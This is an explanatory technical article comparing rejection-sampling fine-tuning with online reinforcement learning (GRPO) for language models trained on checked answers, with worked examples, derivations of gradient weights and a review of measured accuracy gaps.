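# Where rejection-sampling fine-tuning falls short of online reinforcement learning

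## How the two methods learn from checked answers

A language model can learn from its own answers when a program can check them, as with mathematics problems that have known results and programming tasks that have unit tests. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning collects answers from the model, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. Online reinforcement learning keeps sampling new answers during training and learns from both right and wrong ones. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is simpler, but in published comparisons on mathematics it usually produces the less accurate model.

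A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A program called the verifier checks each response and returns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, although some papers use −1 for wrong responses. The pass rate of a prompt is the probability that one sampled response to it is correct.

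### One problem, eight answers

In an invented problem, a bakery bakes 12 trays of 15 rolls and has 17 rolls left at closing time, and the model must find how many it sold. The answer is 163. The model writes eight responses.

| Response | Working | Answer | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 × 15 = 180; 180 − 17 = 163 | 163 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 × 15 = 180 | 180 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 × 15 = 180; 180 + 17 = 197 | 197 | 0 |
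| 4 | 10 × 15 = 150; 2 × 15 = 30; 150 + 30 = 180; 180 − 17 = 163 | 163 | 1 |
| 5 | 12 × 15 = 170; 170 − 17 = 153 | 153 | 0 |
| 6 | 12 × 15 = 180; 180 − 17 = 163 | 163 | 1 |
| 7 | 12 × 15 = 180; 180 − 17 = 173 | 173 | 0 |
| 8 | 12 × 15 = 180 | 180 | 0 |

Rejection sampling keeps the correct responses, 1, 4 and 6, and training makes them more probable. It discards the five wrong responses, so they can lose probability only indirectly, because probabilities sum to one and the correct responses now take a larger share. Online reinforcement learning also raises the probability of the correct responses, but it explicitly lowers the probability of the wrong ones too. An update that lowers a response's probability is called a negative gradient.

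### Filtered fine-tuning

The imitation method has gone by many names, among them rejection sampling, RAFT, ReST and expert iteration. "Filtered fine-tuning" covers them all, since they share the same steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt.
2. Run the verifier on each response.
3. Discard the wrong ones.
4. Fine-tune the model to maximise the likelihood of what remains.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, write the quantity that step 4 maximises as

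$$\sum_{(x,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$$

where x is a prompt, a is a response that survived the filter, D is the set of surviving pairs and π_θ is the policy with parameters θ. This is the objective of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The training code would treat a worked solution from a textbook in exactly the same way.

Single-round filtering samples responses once, before training. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned models on the human-written solutions of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They then drew 100 responses per question and removed those with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation. They kept only one of the responses that shared the same list of equations, so in the bakery example either response 1 or response 6 would also be removed. For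 the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this cut about 53 correct responses per question to about five. Yuan and colleagues added the remaining responses to the human solutions and fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on the combined set, which raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%.

Iterated filtering repeats the cycle with successive models. *AdaSTaR* (2025) distinguishes retraining the base model on the newest data in every round from continuing to train the previous round's model. Restarting from the base model limits overfitting and drift, but Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *B-STAR* that it does not scale to large datasets, and they prefer to continue from the previous model.

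Online filtering draws new samples from the current policy at every training iteration. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics from the Chinese company DeepSeek, calls this Online RFT. It differs from iterated filtering only in degree. Zeng and colleagues point out that iterated training becomes online training when the rounds are short and the optimiser (the routine that sets the size of each update) keeps its state between rounds. They refreshed the samples every 500 steps for nine rounds, whereas earlier work typically stopped after three to five.

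The abbreviation RFT can mean rejection-sampling fine-tuning, as Yuan and colleagues used it, or reinforcement fine-tuning, which is reinforcement learning on a pre-trained model. A result labeled "RFT" can therefore come from either method.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Online reinforcement learning uses the policy gradient, the direction in parameter space that most increases expected reward. Trainers estimate it from sampled responses, each of which contributes the direction that would make it more probable, multiplied by its reward. To make the estimate less noisy, they subtract a reference reward, called the baseline, from each response's reward. The difference is the response's advantage. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older standard algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network, often about as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group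 Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no second network because its baseline is the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. GRPO has since become the default in many projects on mathematical reasoning.

One iteration runs as follows:

1. Sample a group of G responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score every response.
3. Compute each response's advantage within its group.
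4. Raise the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lower it for those with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.
5. Sample again from the updated policy.

The advantage of response i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where r_i is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For the bakery problem the mean is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484, if the variance divides by G, as it does in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a Tencent report on a model for robots and other physical agents. Responses 1, 4 and 6 each get (1 − 0.375)/0.484, which is +1.29. Responses 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 each get −0.375/0.484, or −0.77. The eight values sum to zero. Marking wrong answers −1 instead of 0 would change nothing, because the formula removes both the offset and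 the scale.

Every token in a response shares the advantage of the whole. Response 7 multiplies correctly and slips only in the subtraction, yet its correct first line gets −0.77 like everything after it. Filtered fine-tuning is just as coarse in the other direction, since a response that reaches the right number through a wrong step passes a check on the final answer. (*DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring the individual steps.)

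If all eight answers were correct or all eight were wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group. Some later versions drop such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does this, and it also removes the original penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, to encourage exploration.

Sampling is slow, so trainers often take several update steps on one batch. After the first step, the samples come from a slightly older version of the model. The importance ratio corrects for this. It is the current policy's probability of a token divided by the probability under the policy that sampled it. Clipping limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. The batch stops pushing the probability up once the ratio rises above an upper limit, commonly 1.2, and stops pushing it down once the ratio falls below a lower limit, commonly 0.8. For example,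 if a token in response 5 had probability 0.20 when the model wrote it and has 0.15 now, its ratio is 0.75, so this batch stops pushing it down. The range need not be symmetric; *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* allows 0.8 to 1.35.

Comparisons of the two methods often use entropy and pass@k. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. At low entropy, the eight bakery responses would be nearly identical. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k sampled responses solves. Three of the eight bakery responses are correct, so the estimated pass@1 for this problem is 37.5%. Of the 28 possible pairs of responses, 18 include a correct one, so the estimated pass@2 is 64%.

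### From board games to chat models

Filtered fine-tuning descends from a method for playing board games. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a network to play Hex by having it imitate a slow "expert", a tree search that looks many moves ahead. The improved network then guided the next search, which made the expert stronger, and the cycle repeated. They called this method expert iteration.

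In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) drew on expert iteration to train language models, replacing the search with a check on the final answer. In each round, the model wrote one chain of reasoning per problem, and they retrained the original model on the chains that reached the correct answer. When the model failed a problem, they showed it the answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning as though they had given no hint. They also observed that their procedure approximates a policy gradient in which the filter discards the contribution of every wrong answer.

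Several variants followed in 2023, not all of them for mathematics. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) wanted chat responses that people prefer. They sampled K responses per prompt, kept the one that a learned reward model scored highest, fine-tuned the current model on it and repeated. The method was appealing partly because it needs less memory than PPO, which typically has to hold four models at once, while RAFT can load them one at a time. Because RAFT keeps the best response to each prompt rather than only correct ones, every prompt contributes an example, even when all K responses are poor. ReST, also from 2023, fine-tuned repeatedly on one batch of responses while raising the minimum reward for keeping a response. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) notes that when rewards are only 0 or 1, any threshold between the two selects the same responses, so raising it within that range has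 no effect.

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used only rejection sampling for the first four versions of its chat models trained with human feedback, then added PPO on top of it. The report describes the two methods as differing in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling explores many responses to a prompt, all from the same policy, whereas PPO draws one response per prompt from a policy updated in the previous step. Repeating rejection sampling in rounds narrows that difference, but it also caused a regression. The third version, which learned only from samples of the second, became worse at writing rhyming lines, so Meta mixed in the best samples from all earlier rounds. Llama 3 also used rejection sampling, with 10 to 30 samples per prompt, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

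### Filtering between stages of reinforcement learning

Recent pipelines often alternate between the two methods. DeepSeek-R1 went through a small round of supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning on filtered outputs of the reinforcement-learned model, and then more reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, describes this order as a loop in which each stage produces material for the next.

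*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* follows the same plan. After a first stage of GRPO, the developers sampled four responses per query and filtered them for correct answers, sound reasoning (judged by another language model) and agreement among the four. They used the remaining examples, about a million, to retrain the pre-trained checkpoint because they considered the reinforcement-learned policy's outputs too narrow to build on directly. They then ran a second stage of reinforcement learning.

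Filtering can also be used to merge several specialist models into one. *MintAct* (2026) did this to build an agent that operates phones, computers and websites. It trained one specialist per domain with reinforcement learning, filtered the specialists' successful runs and fine-tuned a single model on roughly 90,000 of them. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), from the video platform Kuaishou, uses the same approach for four recommendation domains.

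In all these cases, reinforcement learning had already shaped the policy that supplied the samples, so good results from the filtering stage are weak evidence that filtering could have replaced reinforcement learning from the start. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) addresses that question more directly. It trains an agent for weather reporting with filtering alone, with reinforcement learning alone, and with filtering followed by reinforcement learning. The filtering step keeps at most two correct runs per question, with priority given to those with fewer errors and turns.

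Such a cap matters because, without it, a prompt gets one training example for each response that survives filtering. The bakery problem gets three, while a problem that the model gets right seven times in eight gets seven. GRPO instead gives more weight to the bakery problem, whose positive advantages add up to 3.87, compared with 2.65 for the easier problem.

| | Single-round filtering | Iterated filtering | Online filtering | GRPO |
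| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of samples | Starting model | Latest model in each round | Current policy | Current policy |
| Refreshing of samples | Never | Once per round | Every training iteration | Every training iteration |
| Samples that carry a gradient | Correct ones, upward | Correct ones, upward | Correct ones, upward | Correct ones upward, wrong ones downward |
| Weight of a prompt | Number of correct responses kept | Number of correct responses kept | Number of correct responses kept | Largest at a pass rate of one half, zero if all responses are correct or all are wrong |

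## Why the two should agree in the ideal case

Filtering and GRPO push the model in the same direction on average, as long as the samples come from the current policy. This holds even though, in the bakery example, filtering throws away five wrong answers that GRPO would learn from. The proof takes a few lines of calculus, and it implies that a measured difference between the methods has to come from a failure of one or more of its assumptions.

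### The gradient of the pass rate

With r(a) for the reward of response a to a prompt x, the pass rate is

$$p_\theta = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\, r(a)$$

Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the gradient of the pass rate is an average over the policy's own samples:

$$\nabla p_\theta = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\, r(a)\, \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\big]$$

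This is the policy gradient, and REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, estimates it by averaging over samples. With rewards of 0 and 1, multiplying by the reward removes the wrong responses and leaves the log-likelihood gradient of the correct ones, which is what online filtering computes. One step of online filtering on fresh samples is therefore one step of REINFORCE.

Negative gradients enter when the trainer subtracts a baseline b from the reward. Correct responses then get the weight 1 − b and wrong ones −b. The subtraction adds −b times the average of ∇log π over all responses, and that average is zero, because probabilities always sum to one:

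$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\big] = \sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The baseline changes how noisy the gradient estimate is, but not its expected value. GRPO's group average includes each response's own reward, which scales the expected update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size, but leaves its direction unchanged. Training only on correct answers therefore cannot, by itself, change the direction of the average update.

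### Three possible responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A and B are correct, with probabilities 0.30 and 0.10, and C is wrong, with probability 0.60, so the pass rate is 0.40. Let the trainable parameters be the three logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The derivative of a response's log-probability with respect to its own logit is then 1 minus that response's probability. The derivative with respect to another response's logit is the negative of that other response's probability.

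Under filtering, a draw of A (probability 0.30) moves A's logit by +0.70, a draw of B (probability 0.10) moves it by −0.30, and a draw of C leaves it unchanged. The average change is 0.21 − 0.03 = 0.18. The table shows the same calculation for every logit, with and without a baseline equal to the pass rate.

| Logit | Expected change under filtering | Expected change with a baseline of 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
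| A | 0.21 − 0.03 = +0.18 | 0.126 − 0.018 + 0.072 = +0.18 |
| B | −0.03 + 0.09 = +0.06 | −0.018 + 0.054 + 0.024 = +0.06 |
| C | −0.18 − 0.06 = −0.24 | −0.108 − 0.036 − 0.096 = −0.24 |

Filtering lowers C as much as the method that penalises it directly. With a step size of 1, these changes raise the pass rate from 0.40 to about 0.50. However, the changes are averages, and a single draw of A lowers B even though B is correct.

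### How much each prompt counts

All the prompts in a training set affect the same parameters. In the ideal case, each prompt's expected contribution to the update is ∇p, the gradient of its pass rate, times a weight that depends only on that pass rate. The two methods differ in this weight.

If the trainer sums the log-likelihoods of all the kept responses, the weight is 1 for every prompt. If the trainer averages over the kept responses to each prompt, the weight is 1/p, because the average gradient of a correct response is

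$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,\big|\,r(a)=1\big] = \frac{\nabla p_\theta}{p_\theta} = \nabla\log p_\theta$$

Keeping one randomly chosen correct response per prompt has the same expected effect as averaging over all the correct ones, so capping the number of examples per prompt moves the weights from 1 towards 1/p. GRPO divides the advantages by their standard deviation, which approaches √(p(1 − p)) for large groups, so its weight approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)).

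Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, express the same differences as objectives. The objective is p for REINFORCE, a function close to log p for averaged filtering, and 2 arcsin √p for GRPO with large groups. The filtering objective is only approximately log p because a finite batch may contain no correct response, in which case the trainer skips the prompt. With M samples per prompt, the weight is (1 − (1 − p)^M)/p.

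| Pass rate | Kept responses summed | Averaged per prompt, unlimited samples | Averaged per prompt, 8 samples | GRPO, large groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 7.7 | 10.1 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 10 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.1 |

The eight-sample column has a neat interpretation. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expands the gradient of log p as a series in pass@k:

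$$\nabla\log p = \nabla\,\text{pass@}1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla\,\text{pass@}2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\nabla\,\text{pass@}3 + \cdots$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term. The later terms reward the model for solving a problem at least once in several attempts, which matters most when p is small. According to *RL2ML* (2026), averaging over the correct responses among N samples gives an unbiased estimate of the first N terms. *ANCORA* (2026) describes the same average as an unbiased estimate of ∇log p when the batch has at least one success, with its overall expected value reduced by the chance of having none. A trainer who averages per prompt therefore already gives hard problems more weight than plain REINFORCE does, so imitation need not favour easy ones.

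These weights are consistent with the earlier count of GRPO's advantages, whose total was larger for the bakery problem than for an easier one. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) uses a form that shows why, writing an update as a coefficient times the difference between the mean gradient of the successes and the mean gradient of the failures. In expectation that difference equals ∇p/(p(1 − p)), so GRPO's coefficient is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at a pass rate of one half. The same update's weight on ∇p is smallest at that pass rate, because ∇p itself shrinks as a prompt becomes nearly certain to succeed or to fail.

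Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the transformed objectives to p itself. For a single prompt, the objectives all rank policies in the same order, and a sufficiently flexible model maximises all of them by answering every prompt correctly. Davis and Recht compare the choice to choosing between two standard classification losses, neither of which is best for every task. The weights can still change which prompts the model learns first, and which it does poorly on if it cannot learn them all.

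### Where a single round of filtering leads

Single-round filtering takes many steps on samples from the starting model, so the argument above covers only its first step. Its destination is also easy to find, however. Given unlimited samples and a flexible enough model, maximum likelihood reproduces the distribution of the data, which here consists of the starting model's correct responses. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, write it with Bayes' rule. For a starting model π₀ with pass rate p₀, it is

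$$\pi^{+}(a\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)\,r(a)}{p_0}$$

This is the starting model conditioned on success. Wrong responses get probability zero and correct ones keep their relative odds, so the probabilities in the three-response example become 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The pass rate is 1, as it would be for any prompt the starting model can solve at all, even once in a million attempts.

*Beyond Human Data* arrives at the same target by treating its method, ReST-EM, as expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The first reweights the model's outputs by their reward, which means filtering them when rewards are 0 or 1. The second fits the model to the reweighted outputs. According to the paper, the key difference from standard reinforcement learning is that ReST-EM uses a fixed sampling policy.

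The target is also as close to the starting model as a perfect policy can be. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities, taken over samples from the first. Every correct response is 1/p₀ times as probable under the target as under the starting model, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{+}\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi^{+}(a\mid x)\log\frac{\pi^{+}(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)} = \log\frac{1}{p_0}$$

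With natural logarithms, this divergence is 0.92 for a pass rate of 40% and 4.6 for a pass rate of 1%. Any other policy q that gives only correct answers diverges more from the original policy, by exactly KL(q‖π⁺).

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues that training without negative examples keeps the model close to its sampler, which limits its progress until it draws new samples. In the ideal case this limit does no harm, because the perfect policy closest to the sampler is still perfect, and a second round would have no wrong answers left to remove. In *Beyond Human Data*, however, several rounds improved accuracy more than one did, which suggests that a round of real training stops well short of that policy.

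### Noisy rewards

The target is perfect only if the verifier always gives the same response the same mark. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) gives an example where it does not. An agent chooses between two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left lever does so half the time. The starting policy picks each with equal probability, so the successful pulls contain two right pulls for every left one. A policy fitted to them still pulls left a third of the time, so its average reward is 5/6, when always pulling right would give 1.

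Repeating the filter solves the problem without using any failures, although Qin and Springenberg attribute the problem to the method's inability to learn from them. Each round doubles the odds of pulling right, so the average reward rises from 5/6 after the first round to 0.90 after the second and 0.94 after the third. The one-round policy falls short because it trains to the end on choices drawn from a sampler that has become outdated.

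The opening line of a solution can behave like the left lever in the example, even though a mathematics verifier is usually consistent. If a model reaches the right answer from some opening only half the time and cannot learn to continue it better, filtering still keeps the successful half of the solutions that begin with it, so the opening stays in the training data.

### Two lower bounds

The log-likelihood of the filtered data is not the pass rate, but it gives a lower bound on it. The derivation in *Beyond Human Data* uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Applied to correct responses from the starting model, it gives

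$$\log p_\theta \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^{+}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\big] + H(\pi^{+})$$

where H(π⁺), the entropy of the target, does not depend on θ. Raising the filtered log-likelihood therefore raises a floor under log p. The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from π⁺ to the current model conditioned on success. It closes whenever the correct responses have the same relative odds as they had in the starting model, so the bound is tight at the sampling policy and again at the conditioned target.

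Qin and Springenberg bound the pass rate itself rather than its logarithm. They rewrite it as an average over the starting model's samples, each multiplied by its importance ratio, and apply the inequality z ≥ 1 + log z to the ratios:

$$p_\theta \;\ge\; p_0 + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}\left[r(a)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\right]$$

The part that depends on θ is again the filtered log-likelihood. The bound is tight only where every correct response still has its original probability, as at the sampling policy, and it loosens as the model moves away from those probabilities. At the target in the three-response example, the true pass rate is 1, but the lower bound is only 0.77. With a starting pass rate of 1%, the lower bound at the target is less than 0.06.

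Even when the bound is loose, the conditioned target maximises both the filtered likelihood and the pass rate. If the model cannot reach that target, the two objectives can favour different policies. Filtered likelihood is highest when the policy produces every kept response in its original proportion, while the pass rate depends only on the total probability of correct answers. If A and B are both correct answers in the kept data, a policy that always answers A has a perfect pass rate, but its filtered log-likelihood is minus infinity because it gives B no probability.

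Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by weighting each kept response by an importance ratio computed from a recent copy of the model. If the copy were always current, the expected gradient would be exactly ∇p, and the method would be a policy gradient that uses only correct answers. The ratios can become very large or very small, so in practice the method clips or smooths them.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after weighted fine-tuning on 1,000 curated reasoning traces, against 56.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The weighted version also gained 3.5 points on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 0.4 on the 500 mathematics problems of MATH500. These results are weak evidence for the theory, because a different model had written the traces and the ratios used the starting model in its place.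 AIME also has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain is a difference of three problems.

### GRPO as filtered supervised learning

The equivalence also works in the other direction. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, start from GRPO and simplify it until it looks like supervised learning. They begin with two assumptions that are standard for language models:

- The state of the environment is just the text so far, and each action appends a token to it.
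- The verifier rewards only the finished response, and every token receives an equal share of the credit.

Under these assumptions, they argue, writing a response is a single choice from a very large set of possible responses, which makes it a contextual bandit problem rather than a sequence of decisions. They then drop the penalty for moving away from the reference model and assume all importance ratios stay inside the clipping range. With rewards of 0 and 1, the GRPO objective splits into a sum over correct responses with a positive weight and a sum over wrong responses with a negative weight. They call the result filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning.

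Their use of "filtered" is broader than the one here, since the second sum lowers the likelihood of wrong answers. Giving every token equal credit is also less of a distortion than the argument implies. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the exact policy gradient multiplies all of them by the same reward. The original GRPO objective departs from that gradient by dividing each response's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one. On Countdown, a game where players use arithmetic to reach a target number, wrong answers eventually grew much longer under GRPO and under the variant that used both correct and wrong responses, but not when training used only correct ones.

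Samineni and colleagues trained three supervised variants on fresh samples: one on correct responses only, one on wrong responses only, and one on both with equal weight. Apart from the division by length, all three have the same expected update direction for any given prompt. This holds for the wrong-only variant because the average gradient over all responses is zero, so moving away from wrong responses means moving towards correct ones. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

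| Model and task | GRPO | Correct and wrong | Correct only | Wrong only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GSM8K | 62.0 | 63.1 | 57.3 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 84.6 | 83.5 | 82.0 | – |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 | 0.0 |

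On GSM8K, the variant trained on both correct and wrong responses scores within two points of GRPO, and the same holds for two larger models. This supports the claim that GRPO's exact advantages matter little there. Training on correct responses alone lowers the score by about three to five points. The theory fits the Countdown results much less well. The correct-only variant scores six points above GRPO on the smaller Qwen model but eighteen below it on the larger, and the wrong-only variant solves no problems. Methods with the same expected update direction can evidently produce very different results.

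Chen and colleagues prove a related equivalence, starting from supervised learning. Their method learns from wrong answers as well as correct ones, and its gradient matches GRPO's on samples freshly drawn from the current model.

### What the ideal case leaves out

The proofs concern averages over unlimited samples. With four draws from the three-response prompt, B is missing 66% of the time. A model fitted perfectly to the kept responses would then give B zero probability, although B is correct and the conditioned target gives it 0.25. Baselines also matter with finite samples, because they change the noise in each step but not the average step.

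Trainers also reuse their samples, and the proof that filtering follows ∇p no longer applies after the first update. Several passes over a small set can teach the model to reproduce those particular responses, including wording that has nothing to do with why they were correct.

When a prompt has a pass rate of 1%, eight samples all fail 92% of the time, and neither filtering nor GRPO then provides a training signal from that prompt. The rare successes keep the expected gradient correct, but a short training run may never sample one. As Davis and Recht point out, no refinement of the policy gradient helps if neither the model nor its trainers can produce a correct answer.

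Finally, the theory describes only the prompts in the training set. Two models can both reach a pass rate of 1 on those prompts, one by learning to multiply and subtract and the other by memorising that the bakery sold 163 rolls. They will score very differently on a benchmark of new problems.

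## How large the measured gap is

GRPO's measured lead over filtered fine-tuning ranges from a fraction of a percentage point to more than ten points, and depends a good deal on where the filtered samples come from. In one comparison, which sampled only once, from the starting model, GRPO led by 8 to 11 points. The best filtering method finished less than one point behind in another comparison, which drew new samples at every iteration and had about 860,000 problems available.

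### A hundred counting problems, sampled once

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tests whether GRPO's advantage comes entirely from how it selects training data. GRPO gets no gradient from a prompt whose responses are all right or all wrong, so it effectively trains only on the remaining prompts. If this selection explains the whole advantage, filtered fine-tuning on the same prompts should do about as well.

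The task comes from *Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe and colleagues, 2026), which studied reinforcement learning with very little data. Each problem gives a range of integers, a few rules for filtering and transforming them, and a final operation that yields one number. One of Chaudhry's hard test problems starts with the integers from 3 to 51, keeps the even ones, then keeps the multiples of 8, squares them, reverses the digits of each square and asks for the median, taking the lower of the two middle values. The six numbers left after filtering have squares of 64, 256, 576, 1024, 1600 and 2304, which become 46, 652, 675, 4201, 61 and 4032, so the answer is 652. Each step is easy, but a single mistake can make the final answer wrong. A program can generate as many new problems as needed, so the model cannot have memorised the test.

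The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pre-trained model with 4 billion parameters. Chaudhry graded each problem by sampling eight responses from it. A problem counted as easy if at least six were correct, hard if at most one was, and medium otherwise. There were three training sets:

- The easy set had 100 easy problems.
- The mixed set had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems.
- The curated set had the 73 problems from the mixed set that the starting model got right at least once and wrong at least once in eight tries. These are the prompts that would have given a GRPO group something to learn from.

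For filtering, Chaudhry sampled 192 responses per prompt from the starting model, removed wrong answers and exact duplicates, and fine-tuned on the rest for several passes. GRPO ran for 300 updates, each on eight new responses to each of eight prompts. Both methods sampled 19,200 responses on the easy and mixed sets. On the curated set, filtering sampled only 14,016 because there were only 73 prompts. GRPO made one update per batch, so it never trained on responses from an earlier version of the model. Both methods trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged.

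Chaudhry spent the tuning budget on filtering, the method expected to lose, which addresses the usual worry in a study like this that the baseline is weak. The 27 tuning runs covered nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes for each prompt set, and Chaudhry used 100 validation problems to choose between them. Chaudhry did not tune GRPO, which used Bauer and colleagues' recipe with a plain right-or-wrong reward in place of their bonuses for format and brevity.

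Chaudhry also wrote down the hypotheses, predictions and a success criterion before the first training run in September 2026. A difference counted only if it exceeded twice the pooled standard deviation across three random seeds and had the same sign on a separate set of 200 longer problems.

### An advantage of 8 to 11 points

The main measure is accuracy under greedy decoding on 300 test problems, 100 from each difficulty level. In greedy decoding, the model always picks its most probable next token. The table also gives accuracy on the longer problems, the average accuracy of eight random samples per test problem, and pass@64 on the first 100 test problems. All figures are percentages.

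| Training | Test, greedy | Longer problems, greedy | Test, sampled | Pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 67.3 | 25.0 | 42.5 | 98.0 |
| Filtering, easy set | 65.9 | 25.5 | 53.5 | 94.0 |
| Filtering, mixed set | 69.6 | 27.3 | 54.4 | 96.3 |
| Filtering, curated set | 66.9 | 28.5 | 51.2 | 95.3 |
| Iterated filtering, curated set | 70.1 | 28.8 | 58.5 | 96.7 |
| GRPO, easy set | 74.3 | 33.8 | 70.1 | 95.7 |
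| GRPO, mixed set | 78.8 | 30.8 | 77.1 | 96.3 |
| GRPO, curated set | 77.8 | 31.5 | 76.3 | 96.7 |
| GRPO, random reward | 47.7 | 22.0 | 33.6 | 91.0 |
| GRPO, format reward | 63.7 | 27.0 | 60.3 | 94.0 |

GRPO scored higher than filtering on the test problems, by 8.4 points with the easy set, 9.2 with the mixed set and 10.9 with the curated set. For the curated set, the 95% interval was 6.7 to 15.1 points, and the leads for the three seeds were 12.0, 10.3 and 10.3 points. GRPO had 5,184 more responses than filtering on the curated set, but these probably account for little of its lead, which was about as large in the other two comparisons, where both methods had the same number of responses.

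The gap is this wide mainly because filtering barely changed greedy accuracy. Its best result is 2.3 points above the starting model, and Chaudhry found that re-evaluating a model on a different machine can shift its score by that much. GRPO's lead over filtering is therefore nearly equal to its gain over the starting model.

Nor was filtering starved of computing time across the board. On the easy set its chosen configuration took 6,920 optimiser steps and 21.3 GPU-hours of training, against 300 steps and 15.5 GPU-hours for GRPO, and it still ended up 8.4 points behind. On the other two sets GRPO was the expensive method, at 25 to 27 GPU-hours against 6 or 7. (The filtering figures leave out the initial sampling and the tuning runs.)

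Filtering scored 2.7 points lower with the curated prompts than with the mixed set, although Chaudhry had expected curation to recover most of GRPO's 8.2-point lead over filtering on the mixed set. That loss is close to the variation between machines, and tuning had picked different learning rates for the two sets, so it is safer to conclude that curation did not help than that it hurt. GRPO scored about the same on both sets, as it should if it ignores uninformative prompts. In the last 25 updates on the mixed set, 61% to 70% of its groups produced no gradient, up from 26% to 29% in the first 25.

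Filtering gained 3.7 points from training on mixed rather than easy problems. Bauer and colleagues had found that mixed problems also helped GRPO, with 100 of them raising accuracy from 31.3% to 44.2%. Matching that took 500 easy problems. In Chaudhry's runs GRPO gained 4.4 points from mixed data, but the result did not meet the criterion, partly because the three seeds on easy problems ranged from 70.0% to 77.7%. Bauer and colleagues' single GRPO run on 100 easy problems became unstable halfway through and finished at 21.9%, well below the untrained model.

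### Hard problems and repeated attempts

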